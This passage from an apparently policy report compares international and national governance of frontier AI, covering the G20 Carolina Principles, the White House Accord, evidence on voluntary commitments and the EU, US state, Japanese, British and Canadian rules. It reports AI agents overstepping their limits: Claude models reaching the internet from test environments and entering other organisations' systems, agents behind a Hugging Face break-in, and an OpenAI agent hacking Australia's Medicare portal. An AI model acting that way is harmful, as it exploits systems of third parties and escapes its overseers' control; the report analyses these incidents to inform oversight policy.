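Trump also rejects regulatory diversity at home. In December 2025 he wrote that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals" from the American states, and he promised an order establishing one national framework. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that taking this power from the states would deny people self-government. The administration could reply that Congress can make rules for all the states and answer to voters for them, while the world has no such legislature. With that reply, the administration could keep the democratic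 argument for national rules but not the argument about laboratories, because Brandeis was writing about American states.

### The lead over China

The Trump administration cares more about staying ahead of China than about having the same rules as its allies. In his introduction to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Vance said in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)). He wanted countries to build power plants and chip factories instead.

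The race with China would be a serious objection to common rules if they delayed Western developers by a year. A two-week test would be much less of a problem, and one test that several countries accepted would cause less delay than several different ones. The race is therefore a reason to keep rules light, whoever writes them, but not a reason to prefer eight national rulebooks to a single undemanding one.

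### The refusal to sign in Paris

Vance told the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and ensuring workers benefit from growth. Aktuálně.cz reports that he called for rules that support the technology's development, so he did not reject all regulation.

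The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, although 61 countries did, by Aktuálně.cz's count. Britain also refused, but for different reasons. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence of support for the American position, especially as its government has since proposed global standards of its own.

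### What the G20 agreed in Chapel Hill

The United States used its G20 presidency to seek wider support for its position. On 1 September, as innovation ministers began a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

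The ministers unanimously adopted the Carolina Principles the next day, with even China and Russia agreeing. U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the meeting "a historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

Several news reports, including Eastland's, said that the principles call on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. But the published text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has no such clause. It does include much of the rest of the American position:

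- Governments should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while remaining free to take part in international discussions.
- They should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
- When they consider regulation, they should take into account what people lose if a useful technology arrives late or never.
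- International cooperation should be voluntary.

A government could sign all this and still support an international testing body, as long as membership was voluntary. This is probably why the EU and Canada could agree to it. Stan warned before the meeting that officials would later cite whatever the G20 agreed when they made rules at home. The final wording gives those officials some support for light regulation but very little for opposing a new institution.

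Relying on sector rules is reasonable for many uses of AI. A medicines regulator, for instance, knows more about diagnosis than a new AI agency would. But TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that existing agencies are ill-equipped to deal with autonomous systems. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible.

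Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who were guests in Chapel Hill, wanted more than the ministers adopted. They raised the need for international standards and oversight, particularly because of cyber risks, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

As of early December 2026, G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their Miami summit, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicts that a joint declaration will be difficult because of disputes over trade, the war in Ukraine and the American decision to exclude South Africa. The leaders could therefore fail to adopt the principles for reasons unrelated to AI.

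### The White House Accord

At home, the administration has turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

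1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

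This is a sensible structure, similar to the way large companies check their accounts. Its auditing requirements are stricter than those of the Hiroshima process, whose Reporting Framework has no auditors. It would also help people abroad, since a developer that controls its models well in California usually sells the same models in Japan.

But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the auditor reports to the company's board, and a foreign government has no right to see the findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. Common standards may therefore emerge without a new international body, but they would be written by six American companies that voters have no power to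 remove.

### How far Washington has moved

The administration takes the risks of frontier AI more seriously than it did in Paris. In December 2025, Kratsios told G7 ministers in Montréal that complete deregulation would not deliver the full benefits of AI because people had to trust the technology. Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. By September, the government was examining the most powerful models before release, although InfoCom describes the tests as voluntary.

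Washington also took part in the G7 digital ministers' discussions in October 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris Call meeting remotely in November, but the administration did not support a joint text on either occasion. It now accepts that frontier models need safety checks and that governments should discuss them, but it still does not want joint commitments on how to carry them out.

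### Comparing the results

Governments learn little from each other's regulatory experiments if the results are not comparable. Suppose country A requires developers to report every time a model enters a system without permission, while country B counts only cases that cause damage. A records 40 incidents in a year and B records five. B's rules might be better, or B might have had 60 intrusions and left out 55 because they caused no damage. The two governments would need a common definition of an incident to know which explanation is right.

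Scholars who favour experiments have recognised this problem. *Learning from Difference* (2008), by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes a system in which EU countries pursue shared goals by different methods, report their results and review one another's performance. Countries remain free to experiment, but they need common measures and someone to organise the comparison.

Comparing countries' rules is even harder for frontier AI because developers sell the same models in many countries. If a European rule leads Anthropic to fix a flaw, Japanese users get the improved model too. A low number of accidents in Japan would then be very little evidence that Japanese law works. The worst accidents are also rare, so a country with weak rules could avoid them for several years by luck.

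### Accidents that cross borders

Brandeis thought a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. This is often true of rules for taxis or schools, but much less true of rules for frontier models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. A model can do this to a computer in another country as easily as to one nearby.

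The economist Wallace Oates attached a similar condition to his case for local decisions in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He argued that local governments should generally decide for themselves if their decisions do not affect outsiders and central provision would not be cheaper. If outsiders bear part of the harm, a local government will do too little to prevent it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety test would cost a developer's home country $50 million in delayed sales and prevent $100 million of expected damage, $30 million at home and $10 million in each of seven other countries. The eight countries together would gain a net $50 million. But the home government would compare its $50 million cost with its $30 million benefit and decide not to require the test.

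Competition between countries does not solve this problem. Romano expected states to improve their company laws because investors can avoid companies incorporated under bad ones. But the owner of a hacked computer never chose the developer or the country that regulated it. The G20 (2026) ministers are confident that consumers will decide which models best meet their needs, but for the same reason, those decisions do not help people who are not consumers of the model.

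Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg after the Chapel Hill meeting that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models. She added that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries", a point that defenders of national rules would no doubt accept.

### Bilateral deals and technical exchange

They reply that countries can share what they learn and deal with cross-border risks without creating a new institution. The G20 ministers encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", or better ways of measuring what models do, and recognised that AI could help trading partners compare test data. The evaluation network already brings government testers together. With enough technical exchange, countries could agree on how to define an incident or run a test and still set different rules, which largely answers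 the objection about comparing results.

Bilateral deals are a less convincing answer to cross-border harm. In the example above, requiring the test would leave the home country $20 million worse off. Another government could compensate it, perhaps with help with testing or a trade concession, but each of the seven would gain only $10 million from the test, so none would make up that loss alone. At least three would have to make an offer together, and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

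Bilateral deals also depend heavily on the wider relationship between the two governments. The United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025 that included cooperation between their AI testing institutes. Washington paused the deal that December in a dispute over trade. In September 2026 it asked developers to keep new models from the British institute, then reversed its decision within weeks. These disruptions occurred even though both governments wanted to cooperate on testing and their testers already knew one another well. A country without such an institute would have less to offer Washington and would need the test results more.

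## Do voluntary commitments change what AI developers do?

The Code of Conduct, the Paris Call and the White House Accord all depend on AI developers keeping promises that no court can enforce. If developers usually keep such promises, governments can make frontier models safer without passing new laws or waiting for Washington to agree; otherwise, they will need binding rules.

### What would count as evidence

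A company can keep a commitment without changing what it does. Suppose a developer already tests whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon, because its scientists are worried about the risk. If it then signs a commitment to run such tests, it will keep the commitment, but its models will be no safer than before. To show that the commitment works, a researcher would need evidence that the developer did something it would not otherwise have done.

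Nobody can observe what a company would have done without signing a voluntary commitment. Researchers can compare companies before and after they sign, or compare signatories with similar companies that didn't. Both comparisons are difficult for frontier AI because there are so few developers and the most careful ones may be the first to sign. Cases where keeping a promise hurts the company are more informative. If a developer keeps its promise by delaying a profitable model or admitting an embarrassing mistake, the promise has probably made a difference.

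Published documents are weaker evidence. A safety policy on a company's website shows that someone wrote it, but not that the engineers follow it.

### What developers report about themselves

The OECD's first review of the Hiroshima reports covered 20 organisations, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* calls the results "preliminary insights". According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many of the organisations used adversarial testing. Those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer adds safeguards. Few had adopted watermarks or other technical tools for marking AI-generated content.

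OECD (2025) may well be right that leading developers are taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it cannot show that the Code of Conduct was the reason. All 20 organisations reported on their own practices, the OECD had no earlier reports to compare with, and every safeguard a developer reported could predate the code. The finding about watermarks is more credible, since companies have little reason to understate their own progress.

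A later, more extensive review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), drew on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so the reports were hard to compare.

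Bogen and colleagues also found most answers hard to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the largest developers, which could have given the most detail, mainly referred readers to documents they had already published. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions effectively asked whether an organisation did something, so "yes" was an adequate answer. The more structured second version of the form may make the reports easier to compare, but there are still no auditors to check them.

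The best sign that the commitments change what companies do is still the internal coordination that companies credit to the reporting. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, notes that many companies valued the preparation as much as the published report. They would probably not have done this work without the questionnaire.

When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that rankings would distort incentives and discourage participation. They had a point, because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. However, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) point out in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that without any evaluation, an organisation that submits false answers or describes poor practices gets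 the same recognition as a careful one.

### The G7's compliance scores

The high marks that the G7 Research Group gives for digital commitments look more encouraging. For the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), the group's analysts selected 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at Kananaskis and used public information to track what each member did about them over the following year. A member scored +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group converts average scores to percentages, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

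One commitment was to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members, including the EU, scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average score was +0.75, or 88%.

This method makes compliance look better than a count of fully kept commitments would. The United States scored 73%, although it complied fully with 12 of the 20 commitments (60%), partially with five and not at all with three.

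The scores also have very little to do with frontier safety. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 70 commitments on digital technology at Kananaskis, of which about 47 (just over 67%) concerned AI. Only two of the 20 commitments that the group assessed were specifically about AI: the promise to small firms and a promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Governments that want economic growth would probably have done much of this anyway. The leaders had said little about frontier safety that year, so there was little to assess.

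Compliance was even higher for earlier summits that paid more attention to AI governance. Scott, in *G7 France*, puts it at 97% for the digital and AI commitments of 2023 and 94% for those of 2024. But these scores also measure compliance by governments, not developers.

### The White House commitments of 2023

An earlier set of promises provides better evidence about companies. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it.

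Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

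The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Test for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
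| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens to understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. Every developer wants customers to know what its model can do and would have published that information without a promise to the White House. Testing for every listed danger costs money and may delay a release, and there was public evidence of it only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

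Scores for securing model weights were particularly low: 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some of the companies that scored zero also hardly develop models of their own.

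Some high scores are misleading too. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. The researchers also gave a company credit for a step toward meeting a commitment even if it did something contradictory elsewhere.

The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. The first group had slightly more time, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they have done six months after signing, and particularly whether the commitments changed how they acted. Governments could easily have asked for such reports in 2023.

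### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out how it would assess dangerous capabilities, which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds.

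Nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise counts 12 developers with published frameworks in December. A publication rate of about 60% is disappointing, because publishing a framework is the easiest part of the commitments to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check.

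Still, Seoul probably did lead some companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the commitments drew inspiration from them, so the summit could have prompted at most nine of the twelve. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in February 2025, in the days before the deadline. They might have done so eventually without Seoul, but it is unlikely that all three would have done so in the same fortnight. This is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment on frontier safety changing what developers did, and it suggests that a specific task with a public deadline works better than a general promise.

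It is much harder to know whether developers follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says this is often unclear and recommends that outside reviewers check. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission such reviews. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical of voluntary commitments as a whole, because companies define the risks, choose the criteria, report on themselves and can revise the commitments on their own. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six aspects of governance and the EU's AI Act as failing on none. But these judgements are about how well the institutions are designed, and a badly designed commitment could still influence a conscientious company.

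### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Few voluntary commitments in the industry could have cost a developer more. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

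Anthropic has a reputation for caution and had helped make safety frameworks common, yet it withdrew the pledge when competition made keeping it a commercial disadvantage. No government had to agree to the change. The withdrawal is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises for the most serious decisions. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, but each signatory sets its own thresholds, and nobody has the authority to rule that a signatory has broken its commitments.

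Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But this is an argument for a common rule, since a developer that has to pause loses less if its competitors must pause in the same circumstances.

One benefit of the public pledge was that journalists and governments could see that Anthropic had changed its position, which they could not have done if the company had only privately intended to pause.

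### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

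OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Staff did not open the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

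Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The delay had three parts, each with a different remedy.

| Part of the delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
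|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they work |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A government contact for urgent AI incidents |

A shared duty to report incidents would have helped with the second part. If developers had been required to notify the affected government within three days of discovering an incident, OpenAI would have written by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The total delay before the prime minister's office knew would have fallen from 92 days to 66, which is useful but still more than two months. A common list of contacts, with someone on call in each country, could have removed most of the last nine days as well.

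The duty would do little about the first and longest part unless it also required developers to monitor their agents. It could even make this part worse by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the breach by searching its old records, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches, or by treating companies more leniently if they look for incidents and report them promptly.

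The definition of an incident also matters. If developers had to report only serious damage, OpenAI could have argued that a breach with no known access to patient records did not qualify. The duty would also have to extend beyond the G7, since Australia is not a member. Developers would need to notify the country where the incident happened as well as their own government.

OpenAI reported under the Hiroshima framework in 2025, so it had already accepted in principle the fourth action in the Code of Conduct, which is to share information and report incidents to governments and others. It also scored highest in the study by Wang and colleagues and was one of only two companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with government, although it earned that point through an agreement with the American AI safety institute. Even so, it did not email the Australian government about the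 breach within four weeks of recording it. OpenAI did eventually report the breach, and the code sets no deadline for doing so.

### From company policy to law

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept much of this and still defend them as drafts of law. Companies try out a practice, governments turn it into a common promise, and legislators later make it compulsory once they know that it is workable. The published safety framework is probably the best example:

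1. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.
2. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to write similar documents.
3. The EU included the idea in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) found essentially the same core elements in a draft of the code, which required a framework with the risk management policies that a developer "adheres to". The code is itself voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.
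4. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The idea went from company policy to statute in about two years, which is fast for legislation. The Seoul commitments may not have been necessary, because California's legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy directly. But by the time they voted, most of the leading Western developers had written a framework, so the industry could not easily claim that writing one was impossible. It is therefore plausible that, for this duty, voluntary texts served as drafts for legislation.

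The Californian law, however, does not require developers to stop developing a model that they cannot make safe, which was an important part of the original promise. Developers must publish their frameworks, but they choose their own thresholds and can change the policy later if they explain why. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Legislators found it easier to adopt a practice that companies already followed than one that might force them to give up a model, so voluntary commitments may be a poor basis for the rules that companies would most like to avoid.

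Many voluntary commitments have not become binding rules. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House Accord, signed in September 2026, was also voluntary, and five of its six signatories had made the 2023 commitments.

Governments could fairly easily make the Hiroshima reports a legal duty. Da Mota and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to submit the reports, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. This would stop developers from staying out, though someone would still have to check their answers.

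The Australian government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for it. If Australian legislators want a duty to report incidents, they can start from the Code of Conduct, but they will have to set a deadline, define an incident and name the office that developers must contact.

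## Can the national rules be joined into a common standard?

Australian legislators who look abroad for a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents will find several. California gives developers 15 days, New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Japan, Britain and Canada have no reporting deadline for frontier models.

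Although their deadlines differ, the EU and the three American states ask large developers for much the same documents, so a company can write most of them once for all four. Getting governments to accept one another's checks is much harder, mainly because the US federal government has no safety requirement for frontier models that a foreign check could satisfy.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the strictest law on frontier models in the G7. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document how they trained it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU.

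The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is similarly capable.

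Once a model is in this category, its developer must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do all this. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Signatories always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also write a safety framework and report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

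These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

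The EU also amended the Act six days before the enforcement powers began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists nine main changes. Most concern other kinds of AI, and none relaxes the duties for frontier models. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

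The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI strengthens the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It would therefore supervise ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models that power it. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says national authorities will handle the exceptions, but a foreign regulator that wants to discuss a frontier model with the EU can mostly deal with the AI Office.

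### The US federal government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), creates no legal duties for developers. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose those partners together. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives the framework's deadline as 1 August 2026, one day before the Commission gained its powers.

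The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models qualify by measuring their cyber capabilities with a classified process. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore not be covered. Publishing the test could tell attackers which skills matter most, but foreign regulators cannot adopt a threshold they are not allowed to see.

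By its own terms, the order also cannot be used to justify mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Congress could still create such a requirement, and the states have already passed weaker rules.

The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House issued legislative recommendations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, which is called pre-emption, or a court can strike it down. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes attempts at both in June. Members of both parties circulated a draft law that would create federal AI rules and temporarily pre-empt some state laws, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic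 discrimination.

Pre-emption could help or hurt international coordination. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal frontier law, other governments would have a single American counterpart. If it only suspended them, other governments would have no binding American safety rules to match.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9×10^25 operations for the original training and 2×10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law applies.

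Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they set capability thresholds, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights. By the time they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

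The law concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

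Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had agreed changes with the legislature that brought the law into line with California's. One change was to define large developers by their revenue instead of their computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

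Much of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) now matches the Californian law word for word, including the $500 million and 10^26-operation thresholds, but small differences remain. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, while California asks only how they approach them. New York also gives developers less time to report incidents.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with substantially the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirements apply from 1 January 2028. The main addition is a compulsory yearly audit by an outside firm, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States.

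The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has sensible protections for the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can read the full versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form, though the developer may forbid copying them or taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

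In all three states, a developer with less revenue must still report serious incidents if it has trained a frontier model. But the penalties in the Californian law and the Illinois bill apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very dangerous model, fail to report an accident and apparently pay no fine under either.

### Japan, Britain and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It mostly promotes AI research and use. The government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must try to cooperate, but the Act has no fines and no special rules for frontier models. A review of the Act, which the prime minister mentioned in November, could change this.

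Britain has no frontier AI law. In July 2024 the government promised one that would put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has yet to introduce a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the world's best testers, but it tests models with the developers' permission and has no power to demand access or delay a release.

Canada came closer to legislating. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. The bill lapsed when the prime minister ended the session of Parliament in January 2025. Canada has since relied on a voluntary code from 2023 and on its AI safety institute. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, writes that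 Canada's June 2026 AI strategy focuses on public investment in infrastructure and on alliances with other countries.

### The rules side by side

| | Which models | Safety framework | Testing | Outside check | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if needed (code) | Compulsory | Outside testers, with exceptions (code) | 2 to 15 days (code) | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
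| US federal | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | None | Voluntary government access | None | None | None |
| California | Above 10^26 | Published | Developer must follow its own framework | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Above 10^26 | Published | As in California | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
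| Illinois (mainly from 2028) | Above 10^26 | Published | As in California | Yearly audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Japan | No threshold | None | None | None | None | None |
| Britain | No threshold | None | Voluntary | None | None | None |
| Canada | No threshold | None | Voluntary | None | None | None |

The rules differ most in their penalties. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million and California's is $1 million for each violation. A company that size could treat a Californian fine as a minor expense, though it might worry more about the publicity. Under New York's act, only the attorney general can sue a developer, and people harmed by a violation cannot, as IRMI notes. California and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

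The thresholds could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with any federal definition that fits the law's purpose, but the legislature would have to enact any changes. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself, which is an advantage if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

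### One incident and two models

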